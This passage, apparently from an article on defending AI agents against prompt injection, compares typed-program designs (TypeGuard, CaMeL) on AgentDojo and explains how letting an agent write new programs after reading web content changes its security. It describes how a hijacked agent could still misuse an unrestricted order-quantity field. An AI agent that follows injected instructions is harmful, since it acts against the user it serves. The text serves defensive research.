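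After reading something, a program can call the model again and ask for another program. The developer's types also apply to the new program, whose limits can be stricter but never looser. The café owner's assistant could discover that C requires a trade account and write a new program to open one. The loop that handles retries is also part of the typed program, so the guarantee covers it, while CaMeL's tracking does not.

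The first results suggest that alternation recovers only part of the task performance lost to security. Garby and colleagues report that the Haskell system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL under the same conditions. It resisted all 105 attacks. Most of the loss thus came from the policies, because many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow. But few of AgentDojo's tasks require a change of plan, so AgentDyn would be a fairer test of alternation.

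Alternation also removes the protection of a plan fixed in advance. Two-thirds of the banking attacks were unlikely to succeed against a plan-first agent because its program never called the necessary tool. An agent that writes its next program after reading C's page may call any tool it has, so its security depends entirely on the types.

Those types need to cover every field that leaves the system. If a developer restricts the delivery notes in C's order form to text the owner typed, the typechecker will reject a program that puts A's quote there. But if the quantity field accepts any number, a hijacked agent can still order 880 kilos.
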